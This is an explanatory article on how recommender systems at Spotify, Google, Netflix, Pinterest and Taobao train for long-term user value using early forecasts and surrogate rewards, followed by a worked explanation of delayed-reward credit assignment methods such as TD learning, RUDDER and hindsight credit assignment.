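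The new forecast is 4.28 days. The total and the first week have a covariance of 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65, so the variance of the total falls to 2.05 − 0.65²/0.5 = 1.205, and its standard deviation to 1.10 days.

With 100 users and the same average, the forecast would rise to 4.92 days and the standard deviation would fall to 0.72. Even with an unlimited number of users, the standard deviation after one week would not fall below 0.60. More users reduce the noise, but Spotify still has to wait to learn how this show's audience will behave in week five.

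### From forecasts to recommendations

For each user, the *impatient bandit* draws an average trace at random from every show's current distribution, adds up the 60 days, and recommends the show with the highest total. Suppose the new show, at 4.28 ± 1.10 days, competes with an established one at 4.50 ± 0.20. The new show has the lower forecast, but its total will be higher about 42% of the time, so it gets about that share of the recommendations. If the show is poor, its share will fall as the data come in.

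Zhang and colleagues measure how much the early data help with the *Value of Progressive Feedback* (VoPF). It is the information that unfinished traces add about a show's average reward, beyond what the finished ones contain. In their Gaussian model,

$$\text{VoPF}(t) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{variance of the average reward given finished traces only}}{\text{variance given all traces, finished or not}}$$

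The VoPF is defined as if every user so far had received the show in question, so it doesn't depend on which shows the algorithm actually recommended. If the only data in the example are 100 users' first weeks, the variance falls from 2.05 to 0.51 and the VoPF is about 0.69.

Let $K$ be the number of shows, $N_t$ the number of users whose 60 days are over, $\sigma_R^2$ the variance of the reward among users of one show, and $\nu^2$ the variance of the average reward among shows. For a version of the algorithm that gives each show a nearly exact share of users, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected regret per user on day $t$ is at most

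$$e^{-\text{VoPF}(t)}\;\sigma_R\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln K}{\sigma_R^2/\nu^2 + N_t}} \;+\; \text{a small rounding error}$$

Everything after the exponential is the bound for an algorithm that ignores unfinished traces. The exponential leaves that bound unchanged when the VoPF is zero and halves it when the VoPF is 0.69.

This bound is loose before any 60-day results arrive. With $N_t = 0$ it becomes $e^{-\text{VoPF}}\nu\sqrt{2K\ln K}$, whereas the regret from choosing blindly is at most $\nu\sqrt{2\ln K}$. With 200 shows, the bound is smaller than the regret limit for blind choice only if the early data remove more than 99.5% of the variance. In the real data, they remove far less than that in the first month, so the formula is a better guide to how the benefit depends on early information than to the size of the regret. In simulations with 20 arms, the ratio between the regret with and without progressive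 feedback followed the VoPF closely.

### Offline results

Zhang and colleagues estimated the starting distribution from real listening data for 200 shows released in late 2021, then tested the method on another 200 from early 2022. The two sets contain 8.77 million traces. In *Impatient Bandits*, an earlier version of the study, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) report that half of the shows averaged between 2.6 and 4.6 days of listening after the first day. With enough users, eight days of data explained 50% of the variance in average reward between shows, and a month explained 95%.

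They then ran simulations in which the algorithm recommended shows to 10, 50 or 200 users a day, drawing a real trace at random for each recommendation. They compared the impatient bandit with three other versions of Thompson sampling. One waited for all 60 days of data, another used only whether the user came back on the second day, and an unrealistic "oracle" received the full trace immediately.

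The impatient bandit did only slightly worse than the oracle. In the 2023 simulations, the day-two version did about as well as the impatient bandit for the first month but then stopped improving, because it settled on a few shows that were good at bringing people back the next day but not at keeping them. The version that waited did badly for 60 days and then caught up quickly. With one of 60 shows replaced every day, it never caught up, because each show disappeared about when its results arrived. Over 340 days, the impatient bandit had less than half the regret of either the day-two version or the version that waited.

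These simulations may be easier than a real service. The traces came from people who had found the shows themselves or through the existing recommendations, but an algorithm that explores would also have to offer shows to people less likely to want them.

### The live test

Spotify ran a two-month A/B test of the filter with hundreds of millions of users, on a home-page shelf of podcasts new to each user. In both groups, the ranking multiplied the chance that a user would try a show by the expected number of days they would listen if they did. The control group's estimate of those days used only people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, with a fixed default for newer shows. The treatment group's estimate also used unfinished traces.

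| Change compared with control, per recommendation seen | Recent shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Users who tried the show | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Days of listening in 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening in 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

The number of recommendations for recent shows rose by only 2%, so the gain came from recommending different shows or finding better audiences for them. The new ranking took recommendations away from the half of recent shows that people were least likely to keep listening to. After further tests, Spotify adopted the method for all users.

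If 30% more people tried the recent shows and total listening days rose by 50%, the average per new listener rose by only about 15%. Most of the gain therefore came from more people trying the shows, even though the filter forecasts how long people will keep listening.

The test doesn't show how well the complete bandit works, because Spotify's ranking used the average forecast instead of a random draw. The team running the test didn't treat exploration as a priority. The control group also had almost no information about new shows, so it was easier to beat than a simple forecast based on the first week of listening would have been. The test didn't include such a forecast.

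### What a new kind of show would do

The reward is the exact sum of the trace, so by day 60 Spotify no longer needs a forecast for the users it has observed. Before then, the method uses data from older shows to predict later listening from early listening. It assumes that new shows come from the same distribution as old ones, and that people who discover a show later respond like those who found it first. If Spotify wanted to maximise something outside the trace, such as whether people keep their subscriptions, the weighted sum would be a surrogate index and, according to McDonald and colleagues, would also need the surrogacy and comparability assumptions.

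Suppose Spotify releases its first daily mini-series, which ends after a week. In the two-part example, 100 users listen on 4 days in the first week. Past shows with such a strong start kept their listeners, so the filter forecasts a total of 9.4 days, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The true total is barely more than 4 because there are no more episodes. Adding users makes the forecast worse, because it rises further while its standard deviation shrinks.

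Zhang and colleagues allow separate starting distributions for different categories, but a new category has no finished shows to estimate one from. They don't test the method on a new type of content. When they replaced the learned distribution with an uninformative one, the impatient bandit did about as badly as the version that waited 60 days. A cautious operator who discarded the old data when evaluating the mini-series would therefore lose most of the method's speed advantage.

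An overestimate tends to correct itself, because the show gets many recommendations and the weeks without listening soon appear in the data. An underestimate can last longer. If a show starts slowly but gains loyal listeners later, a ranking based on the average forecast may recommend it to too few users to reveal this. Thompson sampling would keep recommending the show while its forecast was uncertain, but Spotify's live test did not use this method.

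## How recommender systems are trained for long-term value

The developers of a recommender system first have to decide what it should aim for. Clicks are plentiful and immediate, but a system trained only on clicks tends to promote clickbait. Companies would rather improve retention, which here includes repeat visits as well as subscriptions, but they rarely train on it directly. They mostly train on a signal that arrives sooner, then judge the finished system by its retention in a live test.

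Companies reported all the live results in this section. Their employees ran the tests on the companies' own users and private data, so outsiders can't check the results.

### Why retention makes a poor reward

Retention data are sparse and arrive late. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google (2022) studied 2 million people who rarely visited a recommendation platform with billions of users. Five months later, only 2.3% of them had become frequent visitors. When the researchers extended the study to ten months, they found that those who became frequent visitors typically took 14 weeks to do so.

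A single recommendation also has very little effect on whether someone stays. Suppose a better one raises a subscriber's chance of staying from 90% to 90.01%. By a common rule of thumb, a test needs about $16\,p(1-p)/\delta^2$ people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change of $\delta$ in a rate $p$, so this test would need about 144 million people per group. If the same recommendation raises the chance of a click from 5% to 6%, about 8,000 per group are enough to detect that change. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) compares the problem to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's health over a lifetime.

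Even when someone stays, it is hard to tell which recommendation led them to. A Spotify user may find a podcast through a banner, forget about it, and return to it after a reminder. The banner may have been worth showing only because the reminder came later. Maystre and colleagues add that separate teams usually run the home page, search and playlists, and each optimises its own immediate results. Training for retention would require the teams to coordinate.

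A live test of a whole system avoids much of this difficulty because it measures the combined effect of thousands of changed recommendations, without having to identify which of them kept a subscriber.

### Rewarding behaviour that precedes frequent visits

The Google researchers looked for earlier behaviour that could stand in for retention. They divided 20 weeks of logs into two-week periods and measured several things in each:

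- how varied a person's topics were
- how often they repeated an item
- what share of items they consumed at length
- how many topics they kept returning to
- how soon they came back to the home page, the search page or the page where they view an item

People who became frequent visitors explored more topics but concentrated more on a few favourites. They returned repeatedly to 47% of their topics, up from 15%.

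To choose among these behaviours, Wang and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from only the first four weeks of data which infrequent visitors would become frequent ones. Given one person who became a frequent visitor and one who didn't, the model scored the first higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people who had consumed similar amounts at the start, the figure was only 57% to 63%, so part of the model's accuracy probably came from how active people already were.

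Two behaviours were consistently useful, the time between home-page visits and the variety of topics. The researchers measured variety by *entropy*, where $p_i$ is the share of a person's items that belong to topic $i$:

$$D = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Some researchers argue that a behaviour is more likely to cause frequent visits if it predicts them well in many different groups of users. This is weak evidence, because a hidden cause such as free time could drive both the behaviour and the visits in every group.

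The recommender was already using reinforcement learning, with a reward $R^{o}$ for each item that a person consumed. In one live test, the researchers multiplied this reward by a factor that depended on how the item changed the variety of the person's last two weeks:

$$R = R^{o} \times e^{\,5\,(D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}})}$$

Suppose someone has recently watched eight cooking videos and two travel videos, and each video belongs to one topic. A ninth cooking video makes the mix less varied, so its reward is multiplied by 0.88. The reward is multiplied by 1.53 for a third travel video and by 3.65 for a first gardening video. A video that the person ignores still gets no reward, whatever its topic.

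In another live test, the system received 11 times the original reward if the person consumed the item, soon returned to the home page, and found something else to consume at length.

Wang and colleagues report that the variety reward significantly improved a measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visiting, and that the gains grew during the test. The home-page reward increased visits, mainly among people who had visited infrequently. They show these gains in graphs but don't give their size in the text.

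The home-page result is less informative than the variety result because returning to the home page is itself a visit, whereas a person can watch varied videos without visiting more often. But the test randomised the whole recommender, not variety alone, so it can't show that variety brought people back. The new system may also have improved recommendations in other ways. This uncertainty hardly matters for the decision to launch the system, but it matters to another company that wants to copy the reward.

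### Estimating the value of a habit

Maystre and colleagues start from the theory that people stay with Spotify because recommendations help them form lasting habits with particular shows. Their model predicts the number of later days on which a person will return to the recommended show, rather than total listening across the app. In illustrative offline experiments, this focus reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with more general methods.

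Let $p_1$ be the chance that a person listens to a show today if Spotify recommends it, and $p_0$ the chance if it doesn't. Let $V^{+}$ be the number of later days on which the person will listen if they listen today, and $V^{-}$ the number if they don't. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the value of the recommendation is

$$(p_1 - p_0) \times \left[\,1 + \gamma V^{+} - \gamma V^{-}\right]$$

A recommendation's value is its effect on the chance of listening today, multiplied by the effect of listening today on the total number of listening days, including today. Both effects subtract what would have happened anyway. For example, someone who hears a daily news podcast almost every morning may have a 90% chance of listening with a recommendation and 88% without one. If listening today raises the expected number of later days from 49 to 50, it adds two days in total, so the recommendation is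 worth 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 days, ignoring the discount on later days. For a lapsed listener, the chances might be 20% and 5%, and listening today might raise the expected number of later days from 6 to 12. The recommendation is then worth 0.15 × 7 = 1.05 days.

For a show that the person has never tried, $p_0$ and $V^{-}$ are close to zero. Spotify checked this with a group of people for whom it selected shows but never displayed them. They were about ten times less likely to discover those shows than people who saw the recommendations. Maystre and colleagues therefore simplify the formula and count listening over 60 days without discounting:

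$$\text{score} = \text{chance of trying the show} \times (1 + \text{expected later days})$$

They call the second quantity *stickiness*. A show that 10% of people would try and then hear on two more days scores 0.30, while one that 6% would try and then hear on nine more days scores 0.60. Spotify already had a model for the chance of trying a show. To predict stickiness, it took people who had discovered each show anywhere in the app more than 60 days earlier and related their later listening to their tastes.

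### What the podcast model assumes

The formula assumes that recommending a show affects only how much someone listens to that show. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably false. A new podcast may replace another one, lead the listener to similar shows, or annoy them so much that they close the app.

The model also needs a form of the surrogacy assumption. Among people with the same tastes and history with a show, later listening must not depend on whether they found the show through a banner or by searching for it. This assumption could easily fail, because people who search for a show may want it more. In the live test, however, predictions based on discoveries from all over the app matched later listening almost perfectly.

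The underlying theory also assumes that each user has a fixed chance of leaving the service, regardless of what Spotify recommends. The model is therefore designed to increase listening days while users stay, and it can't learn which shows keep them from leaving.

### The Spotify live tests

In the first test, Spotify showed each person in twelve markets one podcast recommendation on a home-page banner during one week and followed them for 60 days. The control group saw the show they were most likely to try, and the main treatment group saw the show with the highest score.

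For 37% of people, every ranking method in the test chose the same show. Among the other 63%, fewer people in the treatment group than in the control group tried the recommended show, but the treatment group listened to its recommended shows on 32% more days and for 81% more minutes. The median listening time also rose by more than 80%, so the gain didn't come from only a few heavy listeners. If the 37% listened about as much as the control group, the gain across everyone was about 51%. These figures cover only the recommended shows, and some of the extra minutes may have replaced other listening.

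A nine-week test on a larger shelf of recommendations measured all podcast listening. In the first six weeks, 5.4% more people in the treatment group made a lasting discovery, defined as hearing a new show on at least three days and for at least two hours in total. In the eighth week, people in the treatment group spent 1.7% more time on podcasts, a gain that took many weeks to develop. Because total podcast listening rose, time spent on the new shows can't simply have replaced time spent on other podcasts, though it may have replaced music.

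Spotify now uses this approach in several parts of the app. Maystre and colleagues have only offline results for shows that people have tried before. In data on three podcasts, a recommendation often had the largest estimated effect on people who listened occasionally, as in the example of the lapsed listener. The researchers describe these results as correlational.

### Revising the reward by experiment

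Netflix uses a hand-built reward and keeps changing it. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward that combines several reactions to a title, such as whether a member plays it, finishes it and gives it a thumbs-up. In a process the paper calls *reward engineering*, a team proposes a new reward, trains a recommender on it, and compares that recommender with the current one in an A/B test.

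Teams also look at old data to choose which ideas to test. *From Hypothesis to Member Satisfaction* (Joshi, Kohli and colleagues, 2024) lists correlations, causal estimates from past behaviour and the combined results of earlier A/B tests. Simple correlations can mislead because people can only watch what they notice, and the service decides what to show prominently.

Some reactions arrive late, since a Netflix member may take weeks to finish a series. Netflix trains a separate model to predict the missing reactions from what the member has done so far, instead of waiting for them.

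In an invented example, a reward gives 0.2 for playing a series, 0.5 for finishing it and 0.3 for a thumbs-up. After the first evening, the model predicts a 40% chance that the member will finish and a 10% chance of a thumbs-up, so the reward is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.43. A week later, the member has watched most of the series and the predicted chances are 80% and 20%, which raises the reward to 0.66. Pan and colleagues admit that this reward still depends entirely on observed behaviour, because the predictions are based on it. But they find it easier to decide what a thumbs-up is worth than to assign a value to every early pattern of viewing.

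A recommender that does better offline often does no better in an A/B test, and sometimes does worse. Pan and colleagues attribute this to a reward that doesn't fully match long-term satisfaction. For example, if the reward is based on finished episodes, a more accurate model will find more episodes that play to the end, including ones that keep playing after the viewer falls asleep. Netflix keeps the more accurate model and adjusts the reward until the A/B test results improve.

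This can work, but with repeated testing some rewards will seem to succeed by chance. At the usual significance level, a team that tries 40 useless rewards will on average find one that appears to help. An A/B test can also mislead if it measures satisfaction poorly. Netflix says the approach has worked, but neither account gives the size of any gain, so the results can't be compared with Spotify's.

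### Downstream rewards at Pinterest

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest, where people browse and save images, trained recommender models on what people do later in the same visit. These later actions, called *downstream rewards*, arrive much sooner than retention data and are far more common.

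Researchers screened about 1,000 candidate signals offline. They predicted which people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks would be active on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% of these people reached that level. Saving images, exploring related images in depth and showing serious interest in several categories all predicted more activity.

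Before the team adjusted for browsing volume, people who looked briefly at many categories seemed likely to become more active, but only because they saw more images. When the team measured actions per image and compared them with each person's recent habits, brief interest in many categories predicted less activity. A company that copied Google's variety reward without this adjustment could reward aimless browsing.

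Live tests on the home feed covered three kinds of reward, each with 1.5% of traffic for about three to four weeks. A "successful session" is a visit with at least one meaningful action, such as a search or a save.

| Reward | What changes the reward | Successful sessions | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper visits | Later downloads or screenshots add to it | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for brief views (revised version) | Opening an image and leaving almost at once reduces it | +0.16% | +0.35% |
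| New interests | Engaging with an image unlike past interests adds to it | +0.1% | +0.15% |

The reward for deeper visits also raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%. Pinterest later extended this reward to search, related images and notifications, and reports similarly small gains there. A 0.1% gain is valuable to a company with a huge audience, but it shows that a better reward may change people's habits only slightly.

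Based on its offline analysis, the team first penalised any view that lasted less than one second and led to no useful action. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were falling among less active users, a decline that an average over all users would have hidden. The change had also drawn activity away from other parts of the service. The team found that for less active users, a view of more than half a second could indicate interest, so it lowered the threshold for them. With the new thresholds, the trends in daily and weekly users were positive among both more and less active users. Other platforms have seen reversals like the one after the first launch, but on a larger scale.

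### Optimising an estimated effect at Taobao

All these designs begin with a signal that predicts the desired outcome. Researchers at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, tried training on the effect of raising the signal instead. *DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) aims to increase how much each user spends over four days. But the search engine has to score products one at a time, and a user's total spending doesn't show which product deserves credit.

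Their system already has 17 predictions for each product, such as the chance of a click or of an expensive purchase. One model, the *actor*, chooses how much weight each prediction gets for a particular user and search. The weighted predictions give each product a score, and the average over the products that a user saw, adjusted for how many there were, gives a number $P$ for that user. A second model, the *critic*, learns from past data to predict the user's spending $h(z,P)$ from $P$ and the user's characteristics $z$. The researchers then train the actor mainly to increase the predicted gain from raising $P$ by 5%:

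$$E\left[\,h(z,\,1.05P) - h(z,\,P)\,\right]$$

This differs from choosing the score associated with the highest spending, which may only identify people who would have spent a lot anyway.

Offline, the critic predicted that a 5% rise in $P$ would increase spending by 5.3%. Training the actor to maximise predicted spending itself gave a predicted increase of 2.2%. Both estimates come from the same kind of critic that trained the actor, so an error in the critic could both distort the actor's training and make the result look good. The critic also learns from ordinary logs, so if people planning a large purchase search in ways that raise $P$, it may attribute their planned spending to the ranking.

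In a 41-day randomised test, the new score increased spending by 0.36% and purchases by 0.12% compared with Taobao's usual score. The test is much better evidence that the method works, but as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't confirm the 5.3% estimate because it didn't vary $P$ by a known amount. They also list the four-day horizon as a limitation. Four days is too short to show whether buyers were happy with what they bought.

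### Rewarding a whole visit

Reinforcement learning can also treat a session as one episode, so that an early recommendation gets credit for what it leads to. Maystre and colleagues describe a YouTube system designed to maximise viewing time until the end of a session. Two other systems they discuss used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9, which effectively count rewards over about the next 2 and 10 recommendations, respectively.

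A system can account for value beyond a single visit by adding a reward at the end of the visit that depends on how soon the person returns. AURO, a method from Zhang and colleagues, does this and passes the reward back to earlier ranking decisions. BatchRL-MTF learns from old logs how to weight different predictions during a session, using a reward based on how active and loyal users are. SaFRO, a newer method for short-video search, bases its reward on estimated satisfaction with each query.

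At Meta, Zhu, Nikulkov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a recommender in which items compete in an auction. They report that the new system beat the existing one on long-term engagement in a live test. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest avoided reinforcement learning because it needs a lot of data, has to choose among a vast number of items, and requires different rewards for different parts of a service.

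### Is coming back good for the user?

Retention is also a surrogate, and it can fail as a measure of benefit to the user for the same reasons that clicks fail as a measure of retention. Someone may open an app every night and wish they used it less, so even a system that perfectly predicted retention could recommend things that people later regret. Spotify's score gives equal credit for a day with a favourite podcast and a day when the next episode started automatically.

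The Google study states the assumption openly: as people's experience improves, "we imagine users will return to the platform more often". It also says that researchers are still working out how to define a good long-term experience, and that return visits are only one part of it.

Xu, Badam and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* that surveys about items people have consumed can reveal things that engagement data don't. For instance, two people may both watch a video to the end, and only one may think it was worth the time. But companies get survey answers for only a tiny fraction of recommendations, so a model has to predict the rest. If it relies mostly on viewing behaviour, it may miss the cases where people kept watching something they disliked.

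Survey answers about whether people intend to return for similar content may improve a forecast of retention, but they can't show whether returning is good for someone. Complaints are more useful for judging that because they can rise even when engagement does. At Pinterest, people hid and reported fewer images after the revised penalty for brief views, and their visits became longer. This is modest evidence that visits didn't lengthen simply because annoyed people searched for longer.

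Netflix answers the objection by arguing that satisfied members are more likely to stay, so the company and its members want the same thing. The argument is stronger for a paid subscription than for a free app, since subscribers have a reason to cancel if the service isn't worth the price. It's still far from conclusive, because people also forget to cancel, or keep paying for one series that their children like. If a recommender trained on surveys lost subscribers, a company would have to decide whether the surveys or the cancellations were a better guide to what people wanted. It could learn more by asking people in both groups of a long test, months later, whether they were glad they had spent time on the service, but none of the reports on the live tests described here mentions doing this.

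## How a late reward is passed back to earlier actions

Most of the recommender systems described so far train on a signal that arrives before the result does. The alternative is to wait for the result and work out which earlier actions deserve credit for it. Suppose an agent in a simple game can pick up a key at the start or walk past it. It then spends 50 steps looking for apples before reaching a locked door, where it gets a reward of 1 if it has the key and 0 otherwise. At first the agent chooses at random and picks up the key half the time. It has to learn that the key is worth picking up, even though the reward comes 50 steps later.

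### Learning from the full return

The simplest method, *Monte Carlo* learning, waits until the episode is over and adds up all the rewards. The agent keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ of the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each episode, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the return $G_t$ that it actually received:

$$q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,[\,G_t - q(s_t,a_t)\,]$$

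The learning rate $\alpha$ is a small number such as 0.1. If the apples are worth nothing, every episode with the key returns 1 and every episode without it returns 0, so the agent soon learns the difference, and the 50 steps don't slow it down. The method is also unbiased, because the average of many returns approaches the true value.

Its weakness is noise. Suppose that on each of the 50 steps the agent has an even chance of finding an apple worth 1. The apples add 25 to the return on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5, while the key adds only 1. The agent needs about 16 × 12.5 = 200 episodes with the key and 200 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference, by the rule of thumb for A/B tests. If it picks up the key in only 1% of episodes, it has to play about 20,000 to get 200 with the key. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hindsight Credit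 Assignment* that this kind of learner learns about an action only from the episodes in which it took that action.

### Temporal-difference learning

*Temporal-difference (TD) learning* doesn't wait for the end of the episode. It relies on the *Bellman equation*, which says that a state's value is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$v(s) = E[\,r_t + \gamma\, v(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\,]$$

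After each step, the agent adds up the reward it has just received and its current discounted estimate for the next state, and compares the sum with its estimate for the state it was in. The difference is the *TD error*:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$$

The agent then corrects its old estimate by adding $\alpha\,\delta_t$ to it. If we ignore apples and discounting, accurate value estimates are 0.5 for the start of the game and 1 for any later state with the key. Picking up the key therefore produces a TD error of 0.5 immediately, even though the door is still 50 steps away. The apples add little noise because each update includes the randomness of one step instead of fifty.

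But the estimates take a long time to become accurate. If they all start at zero, the first time the door opens, only the value of standing at the door with the key rises. The next time, the value of the state one step earlier also rises a little, and so on. The value of the state just after the key stays at zero until the 51st success. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 510 successes to reach 0.5, which is half its true value. Until then the estimates are biased, and the agent treats the key as nearly worthless.

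Progress is much slower if the agent gives equal weight to everything it has seen, by setting $\alpha = 1/n$ on its $n$th visit to a state, because the zeros from early episodes remain in the average. The same state would then need more than $10^{21}$ successes to reach 0.5. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its bias can grow exponentially with the delay.

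A compromise called TD($\lambda$) uses each TD error to correct earlier states too, multiplying the correction by $\gamma\lambda$ for each step back. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and no discounting, the state just after the key gets $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%, of the correction made at the door. Harutyunyan and colleagues object that this treats recent actions as the relevant ones. In this example, the agent's last search for an apple gets almost full credit for opening the door.

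TD learning has a more lasting problem if the agent can't see whether it is carrying the key. Each step toward the door then looks the same with or without the key, so its value settles at 0.5 either way, and the two choices at the start seem equally good. More episodes don't help. Monte Carlo learning avoids this because it compares the final results of the two choices directly.

### What discounting does to the key

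Discounting reduces the key's credit whichever method the agent uses. From the step after the agent passes the key, the door's reward is discounted to $\gamma^{50}$. The table shows how this affects Monte Carlo learning when the agent also finds apples.

| Discount factor | Value of having the key | Standard deviation from apples | Episodes needed with the key, and again without it |
|---|---|---|---|
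| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 2.8 | about 350 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 1.1 | about 790,000 |

Developers often discount future rewards to reduce the noise from distant events. Discounting does reduce the noise here, but it reduces the key's value much faster.

Discounting also changes which policy is best. With a factor of 0.9, an agent that can get a berry worth 0.01 by walking past the key should take the berry, because the key is worth only half as much as the berry. More training can't change this, since the agent is correctly maximising the discounted return. If the developer cares about the door, she needs a discount factor close to 1 and some other way to deal with noise and delay.

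### Paying the agent for a change in the forecast

Arjona-Medina and colleagues move the reward itself to an earlier step. Their method, RUDDER, trains a network on finished episodes to predict the final return from what has happened so far. The agent then receives the change in this prediction after each step:

$$R_t = g(\text{history up to step } t) - g(\text{history up to step } t-1)$$

Suppose again that apples are worth nothing. The prediction starts at 0.5. Picking up the key raises it to 1, so the agent immediately gets a reward of 0.5. Walking past the key lowers it to 0, so the agent gets −0.5. After that the prediction stays the same, so the agent gets no further reward, even when the door opens. As the agent learns to pick up the key more often, the starting prediction rises. When the agent picks up the key 90% of the time, the prediction starts at 0.9, so picking up the key gives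 a reward of only 0.1 and walking past gives −0.9, but the difference between the two choices is still 1.

These rewards are the same as the TD errors of an accurate value function, but RUDDER's agent gets its forecasts differently. Its network learns from complete episodes, so the result doesn't have to travel back one state at a time. The network is an LSTM, which has a memory that can store an event such as the key for many steps. Its input also includes the apples, which account for most of the variation in the return over a complete episode. The network can adjust for their effect when it estimates the key's value, while a Monte Carlo learner has to average it out.

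If the network's input shows the agent at the door with the key, that is enough to predict the return, so the network may ignore the earlier moment when the agent picked up the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore give the network mainly the changes from one step to the next, so that the key appears in the data only when the agent picks it up.

"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" proves that moving rewards to earlier actions leaves the best policies unchanged if there is no discounting and the rewards in every episode still add up to the original return, because every policy then has the same expected return as before. In the key game, the agent must therefore also receive the starting prediction as a reward, so that the rewards in an episode with the key add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The network doesn't have to be accurate, because RUDDER adds any difference between the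 predicted and actual return at the end. If picking up the key raises the prediction only to 0.8, the agent receives 0.3 at that point and the missing 0.2 after the door. With discounting, the guarantee can fail, because a reward counts for more when it arrives earlier.

An accurate network also lets the agent judge an action from its immediate reward alone. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that if each payment equals, on average, the change in $q$ from one step to the next, the rewards still to come always average zero, so the agent doesn't need to estimate them.

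### Comparison with reward shaping

An older approach, *reward shaping*, keeps the original reward and adds others along the way. A simple bonus for picking up the key can backfire, because the agent may learn to drop the key and pick it up again all day. *Potential-based shaping* prevents this. The developer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and with every move from state $s$ to state $s'$ the agent receives an extra

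$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential is 1 with the key and 0 without it, and there is no discounting, the agent earns 1 for picking up the key and loses 1 for dropping it. The best policy stays the same for any choice of potential, because shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action in a state. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* that changing all these values by the same amount can't change which action is best. RUDDER, with an accurate network, also changes every action's value by an amount that depends only on the state.

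Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that shaping can still leave learning exponentially slow, because the original reward stays where it was. For example, if the potential is only 0.2 with the key, the agent receives 0.2 for picking it up, but the other 0.8 still arrives at the door. This criticism doesn't apply if the potential equals the true value function and drops to zero when the episode ends. At the door, an extra reward of −1 then cancels the original reward of 1, so the agent gets all its credit for the key when it picks it up. But a developer would have to know the key's value already to write down this potential. RUDDER's advantage is that it learns this value from the agent's own episodes.

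### How well RUDDER worked

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small tasks. The one most like the key game lasts 20 moves, and only the first two affect the return. If the agent moves up and then right, it immediately loses 50 but gains 150 at the end, for a total of 100. Any other start earns 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned this task significantly faster than TD methods and three forms of potential-based shaping, and it was also the fastest on the other two. The researchers designed each task to expose a weakness of one of the older methods, so the results show that RUDDER can overcome these weaknesses but not how often they matter.

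The researchers also added RUDDER to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and trained the combination on 52 Atari games. They then looked more closely at four games in which rewards arrive late.

| Game | Frames between action and reward | Score with RUDDER | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 200 | 192 | 56 |
| Solaris | 122 | 1,827 | 616 |
| Venture | 150 | 1,350 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 272 | 4,770 | 1,616 |

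The gains in these games are large, though each score comes from only three training runs. Over all 52 games, RUDDER's final score was higher in 29 and lower in 23. If RUDDER made no difference, it would still score higher in at least 29 games about a quarter of the time by chance. This fits the researchers' view that RUDDER may not help when rewards aren't delayed, because training the LSTM takes extra time.

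They also warn that errors in the predictions can create false rewards. If the network wrongly predicts success whenever the agent finds a red apple, the agent is rewarded for finding red apples. A correction at the end cancels this reward, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent may learn it more slowly.

To divide the return among steps, Lin and colleagues cut each episode in two at a random point and train a network so that its rewards for the two parts add up to the episode's return. The reward for a single step is how much adding that step changes the network's reward for the episode so far. They report that in simulated robot and maze tasks with a single reward at the end, their method learned faster and performed better than earlier ways of dividing the return.

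### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan and colleagues start from the result and ask how much more likely it makes a particular action. They compare the probability that the agent took action $a$, given the outcome, with the probability that its policy $\pi$ gave to that action in the first place:

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{outcome})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{outcome} \mid s)}$$

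The numerator on the left is the *hindsight probability*, which a program estimates from finished episodes. (This is different from the hindsight people have when they rate advice after seeing the result.) The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. In the key game, the agent picks up the key in half of all episodes and in every episode where the door opens, so the ratio for picking up the key is 1/0.5 = 2. The ratio for walking past the key is 0. An action that makes no difference to the outcome has a ratio of 1.

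An action's *advantage* is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that it equals

$$A(s,a) = r(s,a) - r^{\pi}(s) + E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\Big(\frac{h(a\mid s,S_k)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1\Big)\gamma^k R_k\Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the action's expected immediate reward, $r^{\pi}(s)$ is the average immediate reward under the policy, and $S_k$ is the state $k$ steps later. The door opens in half of all episodes, so without discounting, picking up the key has an advantage of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, and walking past it has an advantage of −0.5. RUDDER assigns the same amounts to these actions.

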